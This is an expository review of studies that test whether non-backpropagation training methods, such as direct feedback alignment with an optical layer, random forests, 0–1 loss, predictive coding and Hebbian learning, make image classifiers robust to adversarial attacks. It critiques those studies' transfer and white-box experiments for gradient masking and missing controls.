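In deep networks, feedback alignment often approximates the true gradient poorly. Akrout (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, cites measurements on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 in which the weight updates from feedback alignment were more than 80 degrees from the true gradient in most layers, which means a cosine similarity below about 0.17.

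### An optical layer that blocks backpropagation

Cappelli and colleagues needed such a rule because their defence contains a layer that backpropagation cannot cross. The layer is an optical processing unit (OPU) made by LightOn, the French company where most of them worked. It sends light through a scattering material and measures the brightness that comes out, which amounts to computing

$$m = |Ux|^2$$

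where $x$ is the input and $U$ a large matrix of random complex numbers. The input must be binary, so the network first rounds every value to one bit. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, and backpropagation would also need the entries of $U$, which the material fixes and nobody knows. An attacker with access to the processor can estimate them, but at a cost. For a matrix of about 10,000 by 100,000 entries, the fastest known method takes 72 minutes to get within 32 per cent and 19 hours to get within 8 per cent.

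The network is a VGG-16, which has a stack of convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The OPU takes the place of the second fully connected layer. One step of hybrid training runs as follows:

1. The image passes forward through the whole network, including the OPU, and gives an output error $e$.
2. Backpropagation updates the last layer, above the OPU.
3. The fully connected layer below the OPU receives $Be$, a random projection of the output error.
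4. Backpropagation carries this signal on from there through the convolutional layers, using their real weights.

DFA trains convolutional layers badly, which is why a fully connected layer has to sit directly below the OPU and receive the random signal.

The formula for that signal gives some idea of what the network learns. Let $b_k$ be the column of $B$ for class $k$, $p_k$ the predicted probability and $y_k$ the correct one. Then

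$$-Be = \sum_k (y_k - p_k)\, b_k$$

Training therefore pushes the layer's activity towards a fixed random pattern for the correct class and away from the patterns of wrong classes that the network gives some probability. In effect, each class gets a random code, and the convolutional layers learn whatever features help to produce it. The rule does not penalise fragile features. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the faint texture predicts the code for "cat" about as well as the bright patch does. Adversarial training, by contrast, penalises the network for relying on the texture.

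The OPU blocks the gradient that white-box attacks need, so Cappelli and colleagues tried attacking with the hybrid training signal instead, and separately with a smooth function in place of the rounding and a fresh random matrix in place of $U$. Under 50-step PGD, the network with the OPU was 20 to 40 points more accurate than an ordinary VGG-16. But the attacks on the VGG-16 followed its exact gradient and those on the defended network did not, so the comparison mostly measures how well the defence hides its gradient. Cappelli and colleagues also call the hybrid signal suboptimal for generating adversarial examples.

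### The transfer test

Hiding a gradient does not protect against attacks made on another network, so the transfer test is more informative about features. Cappelli and colleagues attacked a source network, a VGG-16 trained by backpropagation, with 50 PGD steps of size 0.01 on images with pixel values from −1 to 1. On that scale, each step is about 1.3 pixel levels, and the usual budget of 8/255 is 0.063, which PGD can cross in seven steps. The attacks were untargeted, and the test included only images that both the source and target networks classified correctly.

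One target was an ordinary VGG-16. To make the other two, one more accurate than the other, the researchers used the hybrid method to train a VGG-16 without the OPU, then put the OPU above its convolutional layers and retrained only the classifier.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy under transferred PGD | 15 to 45 points | 3 to 10 points |
| Clean accuracy, more accurate version | About 85% | About 72% |
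| Clean accuracy, less accurate version | About 80% | About 68% |

Cappelli and colleagues found gains at every perturbation size they tried, and the defended networks also did better under FGSM. The transferred attack was weaker overall on CIFAR-100, which left less room for improvement. On both image sets, the less accurate version resisted better, which they present as a trade-off that users can adjust.

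The trade-off can also arise without robustness, as it did in Davchev and colleagues' network with standard CIFAR-100 features. A less accurate target may have been tested on easier images, if the researchers chose them separately for each source-target pair.

A more serious problem is that the two kinds of target were not tested with equivalent attacks. The examples used against the ordinary VGG-16 came from a network with the same architecture and training method, while those used against the hybrid-trained network came from a network trained differently. If attacks transfer through shared features, they would fool the ordinary VGG-16 more often even if both targets were equally vulnerable. The ordinary network's clean accuracy of 85 per cent was a fair match for that of the better defended version, but it is low for CIFAR-10, and the network may have been less fully trained than usual.

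Plain PGD is also a weak transfer attack by current standards, so the gain of 15 to 45 points might not hold against a stronger attack.

### Which part of the defence gives the resistance

Cappelli and colleagues then removed parts of the defence, using CIFAR-10 networks that all had hybrid training and similar accuracy. A hybrid-trained VGG-16 with no OPU resisted transferred attacks better than the network trained with the OPU, although they had expected the OPU to matter. Adding only the rounding to one bit did not reduce this resistance. Adding only the random projection did reduce it, and adding both gave a level in between.

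The resistance remained when the researchers trained the network without the OPU and added it afterwards, as in the main test. This indicates that the resistance comes from the convolutional features, since the classifier above them was new. The evidence is weaker than that from Shafahi and colleagues' similar test with frozen features, because this test used transferred attacks instead of the white-box attacks they used.

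Cappelli and colleagues suggest that the result occurs because hybrid training finds a different optimum, another set of weights that also fits the data well. Attacks on features learned by backpropagation would then transfer poorly to those learned by hybrid training. This is plausible, but it accounts for different features without explaining why a small perturbation would fail to reverse them.

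A random code in one layer also does not guarantee different features at the level of pixels. Gupta and colleagues showed that networks with different hidden representations can still respond alike to changes in the image. Attacks will fail to transfer only if hybrid training changes which patterns in the photographs the convolutional layers detect. The random signal might cause that change, or it might come from an ordinary setting such as the learning rate, which also affected alignment in BenShmuel's experiments. The ablation cannot separate these explanations because it did not include a network trained with pure backpropagation and otherwise identical settings.

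### Robust, or only different?

Another of the ablations bears directly on this. Cappelli and colleagues ran two query-based attacks, NES and bandits, that estimate the target's gradient from its outputs. NES adds random noise $u_i$ to the image and averages the noise, weighted by the loss it produces:

$$\nabla_x L(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i\, L(x + \sigma u_i)$$

With $N = 50$ and at most 15,000 queries per image, NES can make 300 gradient estimates. Bandits improves on these estimates by using the similarity that gradients tend to have across neighbouring pixels and successive steps. Both attacks depend only on the network's outputs, so they approximate its true gradient whatever rule trained it. Perturbations were limited to 8/256.

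Hybrid training alone gave no resistance to these attacks. Adding either the rounding or the random projection lowered their success by about 5 points, and adding both lowered it by 20. Cappelli and colleagues were not surprised that hybrid training alone didn't help, because they see it as backpropagation with noisier gradients and think the extra noise has little effect on the finished network.

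That view can be reconciled with their idea of a different optimum if hybrid training produces a network that is as fragile as an ordinary one but relies on different fragile features. Attacks made on other networks would then fail, while attacks that followed the network's own gradient would succeed. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The researchers describe the result for hybrid training alone without giving its success rate, and two equal rates would mean little if both attacks were too weak to fool either network often. They also tested the network with the full OPU against the parsimonious attack, a stronger query-based attack that searches over blocks of pixels. It fooled the ordinary VGG-16 on every image, and the defended network on 70 per cent of images from CIFAR-10 and 76 per cent from CIFAR-100.

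Two further experiments would nearly settle whether hybrid training produces features that resist transfer. One is to generate the transferred attacks using a second hybrid-trained network. The other is a white-box attack on the hybrid-trained VGG-16 without the OPU. That network has known weights and no rounding, so ordinary backpropagation gives its exact gradient. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of images still classified correctly.

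| Where the attack comes from | Standard target | Hybrid target, if its features are robust | Hybrid target, if they are only different |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate standard network | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| A separate hybrid-trained network | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| The target's own exact gradient | 0 | 45 | 0 |

Cappelli and colleagues' transfer test corresponds to the first row, where the last two columns are the same. Their text and figure captions don't report any experiments like those in the other two rows. The second row would need two versions, one in which source and target share the random matrix $B$ and one in which each has its own. If the choice of $B$ affects which fragile features a network learns, attacks might transfer in the first version but fail in the second, where only attacks using the exact gradient would reveal the weakness.

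Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues made a broader claim in the abstract of the April 2022 conference version, *Adversarial Robustness by Design Through Analog Computing And Synthetic Gradients*, where they credited hybrid training with features that are robust to "black-box and transfer attacks". In the 2021 abstract, they credited it only with resistance to transferred attacks, and attributed resistance to query-based attacks to the rounding and the random projection. The earlier ablation contradicts the broader claim for attacks that estimate gradients, so the claim would need new evidence.

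### Attacks that follow the wrong gradient

Most of the other work that seems to show random feedback makes networks robust relies on attacks that also use the random feedback. In a two-layer linear network, $W_2 W_1 x$, with output error $e$, the true input gradient is $W_1^\top W_2^\top e$, but an attacker who reuses the training signal computes $W_1^\top B e$, where $B$ is the random feedback matrix. If these two directions are perpendicular, a small step along the second leaves the loss unchanged to first order, however fragile the network is. If they are 80 degrees apart, a small step along the second achieves about 17 per cent of the largest increase in loss possible under the same $\ell_2$ budget, so an attack of size 8 does roughly as much damage as an attack of size 1.4 along the true gradient.

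Akrout trained small LeNets either with backpropagation or with feedback alignment in every layer, and attacked each with FGSM and two ten-step attacks that used the network's own training signal. On MNIST, the feedback alignment network kept about 97 per cent accuracy at every perturbation size up to 1, while the backpropagation network's accuracy fell to almost zero. Akrout described this as "actual robustness".

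The attack allowed changes large enough to turn every digit plain grey, which takes a change of only 1 whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, so it must have missed some adversarial examples. Akrout's transfer test found some of them when examples made on the backpropagation network fooled the one trained with feedback alignment, which is a sign of gradient masking.

Akrout also reports that examples made with feedback alignment did not fool the backpropagation network on MNIST. This is weak evidence about shared features, since those examples did not fool the network used to make them either.

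On CIFAR-10 the two networks differed less. Both lost accuracy under attack, though the feedback alignment network lost it more slowly. Adversarial examples made on the backpropagation network again fooled the feedback alignment network, and those made on the feedback alignment network fooled the backpropagation network more often as the perturbation grew. So a network trained entirely with random feedback can still be vulnerable to attacks made on one trained with backpropagation.

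Akrout's result is compatible with that of Cappelli and colleagues, who found that fewer attacks succeeded, not that none did. Akrout's networks were much smaller and used random feedback throughout, whereas hybrid training uses it at a single point. His perturbation sizes also rose in steps of 0.1, so on a scale of 0 to 1 the smallest was about three times 8/255. Features that are merely different might resist transfer at 8/255 but not at three times that size. But his result does mean that random feedback by itself gives no general protection against transfer.

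*Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* (Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, 2021) compared more training rules on larger networks. Some of these rules send back only the signs of the forward weights and replace their sizes with a constant or random numbers. The last column shows how accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed under FGSM and three versions of PGD, with perturbations of up to 0.1.

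| Training rule | CIFAR-10 accuracy, ResNet-20 | ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-18 | Under white-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 90.0% | 69.6% | Falls |
| True signs, constant size | 89.4% | 65.0% | Falls |
| True signs, random sizes | 88.8–88.9% | 62.8–63.5% | Falls less than with constant size |
| Feedback alignment | 70.4% | 14.8% | Hardly falls |
| DFA | 67.8% | 17.6% | Hardly falls |

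The networks appear more robust as the backward signal gets further from the true gradient. This would be expected if the attacks used the same signal as the training, as Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout imply. They suggest that noise in the gradients could make such attacks less effective on networks trained with feedback alignment. But noise that weakens the attack does not necessarily make the network harder to fool.

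The benchmark also includes two attacks that use no gradients, run on 500 images. Under Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, random feedback gave no improvement over backpropagation. Networks trained with feedback alignment or with the true signs resisted an attack that changes one to five pixels by any amount, but limiting the number of pixels is a different constraint from the $\ell_\infty$ budget. The benchmark includes no transferred attacks, so it doesn't test the transfer result of Cappelli and colleagues. Its results do agree with their finding that hybrid training alone fails against query-based attacks.

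### DFA on top of features that are already robust

Later in 2021, part of the same group added the optical layer to adversarially trained networks. In *ROPUST*, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) took nine robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, froze their convolutional layers and replaced each classifier with a fully connected layer, the OPU and a final layer. They trained the new classifiers for ten passes through ordinary images, using DFA to carry the error past the OPU. Training typically took about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

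Accuracy under AutoAttack rose for all nine models. For this test the researchers avoided attacks based on the DFA signal, citing Akrout's work as evidence that such attacks are ineffective. They instead used the slope of a smooth function for the rounding and a fixed random matrix in place of the unknown $U^\top$. They note that this setup resembles feedback alignment, so it shares the weakness they wanted to avoid.

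What happened when the attacker knew more about $U$ supports this. The researchers gave the attack a mixture of the true matrix and a random one,

$$U' = \alpha U + (1-\alpha) R$$

for some share of the matrix's columns, with the other columns random. Accuracy dropped sharply once $\alpha$ and the share of known columns passed a threshold. They argue that real methods for recovering $U$ do not get that far, and that the defended model then still does better than the original. Even so, much of the gain depends on a secret matrix, and a secret matrix does not make the features more stable.

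The researchers also made attacks on each original model and transferred them to its ROPUST version. The ROPUST version's accuracy was again higher than the original's under direct attack, but almost any change to a network would produce some gain by that standard, because an attack usually works best on the model it was made on. When the researchers removed the rounding, DFA, the secrecy of the matrix and the squaring of the output one at a time from one of the models, its performance under transferred attacks barely changed, so DFA did little or nothing to protect against transfer in this case.

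This result probably differs from the earlier ablation, in which hybrid training was the whole cause, because the training could reach different layers. In the first study the random signal shaped the convolutional features, but in the second those features were frozen, so DFA could affect only the new layer above them. Both results are consistent with the idea that resistance to transfer comes from the convolutional features, but only the first study is evidence that hybrid training gives those features any resistance.

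Removing DFA caused a large drop in accuracy under the white-box attack, which *ROPUST* takes as a sign that DFA can generate "partially robust features". Accuracy also dropped sharply when the matrix was no longer secret, so an attacker with a better gradient did far more damage even to a classifier trained with DFA. Under Square Attack, no single component made any difference. Retraining an ordinary classifier on unperturbed images gave the same improvement as the full defence, and the researchers could not explain why. In any test of a new training rule, part of the apparent benefit may therefore come from retraining.

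### More accurate versions of DFA

Recent work on DFA has mostly tried to close the accuracy gap with backpropagation. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to the fixed feedback matrix $B$ in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*. In backpropagation, the signal that reaches a layer depends on how all the layers above it respond to the image. A fixed $B$ sends back the same ten class patterns for every image, and the mismatch with backpropagation's signal grows with the number of layers $B$ stands in for.

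Their method, NDFA, gives each layer a small two-layer network $G_l$ that learns to predict the label from the layer's activity. The error then passes back through the slopes of that small network, written $J_{G_l}$:

$$\delta_l = \left(J_{G_l}(h_l)\, e\right) \odot \sigma'(a_l)$$

The ResNet experiments used a network divided into modules, with direct feedback to each module and backpropagation inside it. Hybrid training is similar, but with a single break in backpropagation, near the output. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 and then CIFAR-100.

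| Network | Backpropagation | DFA | NDFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 81.4 / 51.4 | 71.6 / 36.0 | 78.6 / 47.9 |
| AlexNet | 91.0 / 61.3 | 80.7 / 48.0 | 87.4 / 61.7 |
| ResNet-32, 4 modules | 92.2 / 68.0 | 72.7 / 27.2 | 85.4 / 55.4 |
| ResNet-32, 16 modules | 92.2 / 68.0 | 60.6 / 15.2 | 81.5 / 50.5 |

DFA loses more accuracy as the number of breaks increases, which helps explain why Cappelli and colleagues lost so little with only one break. On ImageNet, a ResNet-32 split into three modules reached 44.2 per cent accuracy with DFA, 61.3 with NDFA and 69.2 with backpropagation. A small vision transformer reached only 0.7 per cent with DFA, but 66.3 with NDFA.

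Lin and colleagues' main experiments measure accuracy, training speed and resemblance to brain recordings, and include no adversarial attacks. Their method could still help test the explanation that hybrid-trained features are only different. On CIFAR-10, its error signals were closer to backpropagation's than those of earlier DFA methods. If hybrid training resists transferred attacks because it departs from backpropagation, replacing the random matrix with a learned network like theirs should make attacks from ordinary networks more successful. If the feedback came closer to backpropagation's but the resistance stayed the same, the random feedback would be an unlikely cause, and the learning rate or some other detail of training would be worth testing.

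## What do other training methods and kinds of features show?

DFA hybrid training keeps most of backpropagation and changes the error signal at a single layer. Some researchers have changed even less, replacing only the top of an ordinary network. Others have trained networks by trial and error to minimize the number of mistakes (the 0–1 loss), used learning rules modelled on the brain (predictive coding and Hebbian learning), or given classifiers hand-designed edge features. Several of these models withstand attacks that fool ordinary networks, but none of the experiments shows that robust features are the reason. The suitable checks that researchers ran mostly point to weak attacks or to features that are different but not more robust.

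The table starts with the smallest departure from standard training. Clean accuracy is for CIFAR-10.

| Target | What differs from standard training | Source of the attack | Clean accuracy | Main missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a Gaussian process on top | The last layer | Ordinary network with the same lower design | 77.5% | A second ordinary network as a target |
| Network with a random forest on top | The upper layers, replaced after training | The network that supplied the lower layers | 82.7% and 90.6% | A new ordinary classifier on the same layers |
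| 0–1 loss network | Search replaces gradients | Linear classifier or small standard network | 84.2% on two classes, 46.4% on ten | A strong direct attack |
| Predictive coding network | Each layer learns from its own prediction errors | Ordinary networks | 22.6% | A second ordinary network, on the same images |
| Hebbian network | No labels or error signal in the main layer | None | 50.3% | Any transferred attack |
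| Classifiers on edge features | People design the features | VGG-16 | 23% to 41% | Random noise, and images kept out of training |

### A different classifier on top of the network

A Gaussian process classifies an input by comparing it with a set of reference points, and its predictions become uncertain when the input resembles none of them. In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) put a Gaussian process on top of a convolutional network and trained the two together by backpropagation. They hoped the hybrid would be less confident about altered images and harder to fool.

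One test on CIFAR-10 compared the hybrid with an ordinary network that had the same convolutional layers. It used Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that causes an error, on 1,000 images that both models classified correctly. Examples made on the ordinary network fooled the hybrid 1.2 per cent of the time, and examples made on the hybrid fooled the ordinary network 1.6 per cent of the time.

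In the same experiment on MNIST, the hybrid had no advantage over a second, deeper ordinary network. Examples made on a small ordinary network caused 0.9 per cent error in the hybrid and 0.3 per cent in the deeper network. All these rates are probably low because the attack barely crosses the source network's decision boundary, as in Szegedy and colleagues' original search. Bradshaw and colleagues also transferred FGSM examples, whose perturbations can be much larger, from the small network, and the hybrid had about the same error on them as the deeper network.

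The direct attacks are hard to interpret too. Carlini and Wagner's attack failed on 207 of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against the hybrid, but on none against the ordinary network. The attack has no preset limit on how much it can change an image, so these failures are one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues describe. Both CIFAR-10 models were very fragile under white-box FGSM, though the hybrid was somewhat less so.

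Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, made a larger change by replacing a network's upper layers with a random forest. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then trained the forest on the output of the layers they kept. A forest has no useful gradient, so the researchers attacked the original networks and tested the resulting images on the hybrids. The attacks were targeted and again used Carlini and Wagner's method. They succeeded every time on the original networks, but only 4.8 per cent of the time on the AlexNet hybrid and 9.7 per cent on the VGG-16 hybrid. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 83.4 to 82.7 per cent for AlexNet and from 93.5 to 90.6 per cent for VGG-16.

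The result depended heavily on where the forest began.

| Network | Forest begins after | Clean accuracy | Success of transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 7th activation layer | 83.3% | 36.9% |
| AlexNet | 6th activation layer | 82.7% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16 | 14th activation layer | 93.6% | 57.3% |
| VGG-16 | 7th activation layer | 84.4% | 5.6% |

The lower forests may have resisted the attack because they leave out the layers where it does most of its damage. In AlexNet, the average attack changed the fifth activation layer's output by 17 per cent of its size and the eighth's by 62 per cent. If the forest itself gave the protection, forests near the top of the network should have worked nearly as well. An ordinary classifier newly trained on the same lower layers might have resisted as well as the forest did, but the comparison does not include one. The attack was also only just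 strong enough to fool the original network, as in Bradshaw and colleagues' test.

Ding and colleagues ran another test in which the hybrid's advantage disappeared. They trained a separate source model to imitate each target, using labels from the target, and made untargeted FGSM examples on it. With changes of up to 0.1, or about 25/255, the attack fooled the VGG-16 hybrid 69.7 per cent of the time and plain VGG-16 70.3 per cent of the time. At 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the rates were 12.5 and 13.1 per cent. The rates for the AlexNet pair were similarly close at both sizes. This comparison is fairer because each target was attacked from a source trained to resemble it, although the attacker needed queries to train that source.

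The query-based results fit this reading. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from small differences in the output, succeeded 86.8 per cent of the time on VGG-16 and 3.6 per cent on its hybrid. But a forest's output changes only in jumps, so ZOO has little to follow. An attack that needs only the predicted label found errors at almost the same distance from the original image, 5.66 for VGG-16 and 5.74 for the hybrid. (That test used 100 images and few steps, so neither figure is the shortest possible distance.)

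### Networks trained to make as few errors as possible

Unlike cross-entropy, the 0–1 loss only counts mistakes. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, threshold $w_0$ and labels $y_i = \pm 1$, it is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \mathrm{sign}\left(y_i(w \cdot x_i + w_0)\right)\right)$$

which is the share of the $n$ training images that the classifier gets wrong. A small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so the loss has no useful gradient and backpropagation cannot reduce it.

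Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models*, used a coordinate search instead. The search starts with random weights and a random sample of the training images. It tries changing randomly selected weights one at a time, adjusts the threshold, and keeps the change that removes the most errors. They trained a linear classifier and a network with 20 hidden units that each output only +1 or −1 this way, and compared them with a linear support vector machine (SVM) and an ordinary network with 20 hidden units.

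The main transfer test used only two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and automobiles, and allowed perturbations of up to 0.0625, or about 16/255. The figures are percentage accuracy, and asterisks mark white-box attacks.

| Source | Linear SVM | Linear 0–1 | Standard network | 0–1 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.2 | 81.1 | 88.7 | 84.2 |
| Linear SVM | 0.0* | 41.3 | 0.5 | 70.1 |
| Linear 0–1 | 76.0 | 0.8* | 86.0 | 84.5 |
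| Standard network | 0.0 | 43.5 | 0.4* | 63.7 |
| 0–1 network | 81.7 | 80.0 | 88.5 | 66.9* |

The attack made on the standard network left that network with 0.4 per cent accuracy and the 0–1 network with 63.7 per cent. This comparison is unfair because the attack was white-box only for the standard network. Attacks made on the SVM allow a fairer comparison, because neither network was the source. The gap was just as large under those attacks, with 0.5 per cent accuracy for the standard network and 70.1 per cent for the 0–1 network.

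A model can resist transferred attacks without having robust features. The linear 0–1 classifier kept more than 40 per cent accuracy under attacks transferred from the SVM and the standard network, but only 0.8 per cent under a direct attack. Because the classifier is linear, no attack within the budget can be stronger than this direct one, so the classifier's features are certainly fragile.

Linear 0–1 classifiers also seem to differ from one training run to the next. Xue and colleagues trained them to imitate other models, then used them to create attacks on those models. The attacks hardly affected any target, including another linear 0–1 classifier. Source and target agreed on most ordinary images but on far fewer altered ones. The researchers attribute this to the 0–1 loss having many different solutions. The search for weights probably contributes too, because its result depends on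 the random starting weights.

The evidence on the two-layer 0–1 network is less clear. The white-box attack perturbed the image against one hidden unit at a time and kept the first perturbation that caused an error. The network was 66.9 per cent accurate under this attack and 63.7 per cent accurate under the attack transferred from the standard network, so the white-box attack must have missed some errors. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the most powerful attack. They also note that they have no evidence that their models would resist query-based attacks that need no trained source model.

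They attribute the poor transfer mainly to how different losses treat outliers. An SVM uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y\, w \cdot x)$, which grows as an image moves farther onto the wrong side of the boundary. Suppose one boundary misclassifies a single unusual image by a score of 5, for a hinge loss of 6. Another misclassifies two images by 0.5 each, for a total hinge loss of 3. SVM training selects the second boundary, while training on the 0–1 loss selects the first because it makes only one error. If the two boundaries have different orientations, the perturbations that cross them also point in different directions.

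On MNIST, the models separated the two chosen digits almost perfectly, so there should be few outliers and the boundaries should agree. Attacks did transfer better there. Those made on the SVM reduced the linear 0–1 classifier's accuracy to 8.1 per cent, below the SVM's own 11.9 per cent. But the MNIST budget was 0.3, nearly five times as large, which could also explain the better transfer.

Xue and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that MNIST differs because its pixels are nearly all black or white. They converted the CIFAR-10 pixels to 0 or 1 and retrained the models. Transfer became even weaker, and the 0–1 network kept 76.3 per cent accuracy under attacks from the standard network, compared with 78.6 per cent on clean images. This is evidence against the pixel explanation, but it does not directly support the one about outliers. Adding mislabelled images to MNIST at a fixed budget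 would test the outlier explanation more directly.

Their other explanation concerns the hidden units. In a standard network with sigmoid units, lowering a unit's input from 2 to 0.5 lowers its output from 0.88 to 0.62, and many such shifts can add up to change the network's answer. If a unit can output only +1 or −1, its output stays the same until its input changes sign. That could make a network more stable, but it also removes the gradient that an attacker would follow.

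On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, a single 0–1 network reached 34.3 per cent accuracy, and a majority vote of 32 reached 46.4 per cent. Standard networks reached a similar 47.4 per cent with voting, so the low accuracy is partly due to the networks' small size. When attacked using a source trained for 20 rounds to imitate each target, the 0–1 networks were 24 percentage points more accurate than the standard ones. Voting may have contributed to that lead because the 0–1 networks differed more from one another, and voting can help any ensemble of fragile networks in this way.

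The advantage over convolutional networks was also small. Xue and colleagues chose frogs and ships, the pair of classes that their 0–1 network separated best, and enlarged the network to 400 hidden units. It resisted attacks made using a convolutional network about as well as two simple convolutional networks did.

### Learning rules modelled on the brain

In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the layer next to it. The units adjust their activity until the prediction errors are small, and each weight then changes according to the activity and error at its two ends. In *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024) attacked ordinary networks and measured whether a predictive coding network classified the altered images correctly. They then had the predictive coding network adjust the images and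 passed the adjusted images back to the ordinary networks.

On MNIST, the predictive coding network correctly classified 70 per cent of the examples that had fooled a fully connected network and 68 per cent of those that had fooled a convolutional one. After it adjusted the images, the two ordinary networks classified 81 and 84 per cent of them correctly. These figures cover only images that the predictive coding network classified correctly before the attack, and its clean accuracy was 74.2 per cent. Another ordinary network might have done at least as well. In Bradshaw and colleagues' experiment, ordinary MNIST networks correctly classified about 99 per cent of the adversarial examples made on each other, though Ganjidoost and Orchard used a wider range of attacks.

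The abstract claims an improvement in robustness of about 65 per cent on CIFAR-10, where the predictive coding network was trained on only 5,000 images and reached 22.6 per cent clean accuracy. Testing robustness only on images that such a network already classifies correctly can be very misleading. A model that labels every image "frog" has 10 per cent accuracy, but it would appear fully robust on this test because no attack can change its answer.

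Hebbian learning changes a weight according to the activity of the two units it connects, without sending back an error. Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, used the rule

$$\Delta w_{ik} = \eta\, y_k\,(x_i - u_k w_{ik})$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $u_k$ is the total weighted input to unit $k$, and $y_k$ is that unit's output after a softmax across the layer. The softmax makes the units compete, and the one that responds most strongly to an image moves its weights furthest towards it. Each unit therefore comes to represent the average of a group of similar images. The rule uses no labels, which enter only when the researchers assign classes to the finished units or train a classifier on top of them.

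Moraitis and colleagues tested robustness with white-box PGD and random noise on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. On MNIST, changes of 16/255 reduced a standard network's accuracy to about 50 per cent, while it took changes of 64/255 to reduce the Hebbian network's accuracy as much. At that size, some of the altered digits had begun to look like other digits. Neither test measures transfer. Testing the Hebbian network on attacks made on the standard network would have measured it, and would have helped to check the white-box result for gradient masking.

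For CIFAR-10, Moraitis and colleagues report only clean accuracy, which was 50.3 per cent. Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, raised this to 80.3 per cent by stacking convolutional layers, each trained with the Hebbian rule, and adding a linear classifier. Their four-layer network trained by backpropagation reached 84.0 per cent. The two networks are close enough in accuracy for a fair transfer test, which would attack both with adversarial examples made on separate networks of each kind.

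Spiking networks, which also borrow from the brain, have units that send brief pulses over a series of time steps instead of passing on a single number. In that field, "hybrid training" means converting an ordinary trained network into a spiking one and then training it further, which is unrelated to DFA. The conversion matters for transfer tests because the spiking network starts with the ordinary network's weights, making the two unusually similar. Attacks from that ordinary network may transfer better than attacks from an independently trained one, so tests should report the two results separately. White-box attacks also need care because a pulse is all or nothing and, like rounding, has no useful slope for the attacker to follow.

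### Edge features designed by hand

Classifiers that use a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) do not learn their features. The method converts a photograph to greyscale, divides it into small cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. ("Gradient" here means a change in brightness across the image, not the gradient of a loss.) It then rescales the numbers within blocks of one or more cells. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues tested in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (January 2026) whether this coarse summary would filter out an attack on a neural network.

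Hsain and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 64 by 64 pixels and used a single VGG-16 to make FGSM and ten-step PGD examples. They tested these on four classical classifiers (nearest neighbours, a decision tree, and a linear and a kernel SVM) and a small neural network, all trained on HOG features. With a budget of 4/255, FGSM reduced the classical classifiers' accuracy by between 16.6 and 59.1 per cent of its original value, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings. The same examples reduced AlexNet's accuracy by 14.4 per cent. Hsain and colleagues concluded that HOG features give no inherent protection.

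The size of these losses is doubtful because the researchers apparently tested the classifiers on the images used to train them. They attacked the full training set and fitted the final classifiers to all of the original data. They report clean accuracies of 98 per cent for VGG-16 and 90 per cent for AlexNet, which match the networks' training accuracies rather than their test accuracies of 89 and 84 per cent. Cross-validation, which tests each classifier on images left out of its training, gave much lower clean accuracy for three of the four classical classifiers. The table shows accuracy in per cent for one HOG setting.

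| Classifier | Clean, as reported | Clean, cross-validated | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 37.0 | 13.9 | 25.9 |
| Decision tree | 35.2 | 23.4 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| Linear SVM | 42.0 | 41.3 | 27.4 | 32.5 | 17.7 | 27.2 |
| Kernel SVM | 74.3 | 33.4 | 31.0 | 43.2 | 13.2 | 25.8 |

The nearest-neighbour classifier shows how this could exaggerate the damage. It classifies an image by a vote among the three most similar stored images. For an unaltered training image, one of those three is its own stored copy, so the right answer starts with one vote. Any change that moves the image away from its stored copy can remove that vote, whether or not the change is adversarial.

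The kernel SVM's accuracy on its training images fell from 74.3 to 31.0 per cent under FGSM at 4/255, but it scored only 33.4 per cent on new images without any attack. Much of the reported drop may therefore come from losing memorised answers. It is unknown how much the attack would reduce accuracy on new images, because memorisation may also have helped the classifier with some of the altered training images.

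The linear SVM gives the best evidence that the attack transferred, because it memorised very little. FGSM reduced its accuracy by about a third at 4/255 and by more than half at 8/255. At 8/255, FGSM also reduced the other three classifiers' accuracy to well below their cross-validated accuracy. Perturbations made on a convolutional network can therefore harm a classifier whose features were not trained at all, so getting features in an unusual way is not enough to prevent transfer.

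A test with random noise of the same size would have shown how much of this damage was adversarial. Moving neighbouring pixels up and down by a few levels in a patch of plain sky creates faint edges. When HOG rescales each cell separately, those edges can count as much as strong ones elsewhere, and noise would have a similar effect. Rescaling over blocks of three by three cells helped. The kernel SVM then had 59.8 per cent accuracy under FGSM at 4/255, down from a reported 86.2 per cent on clean images.

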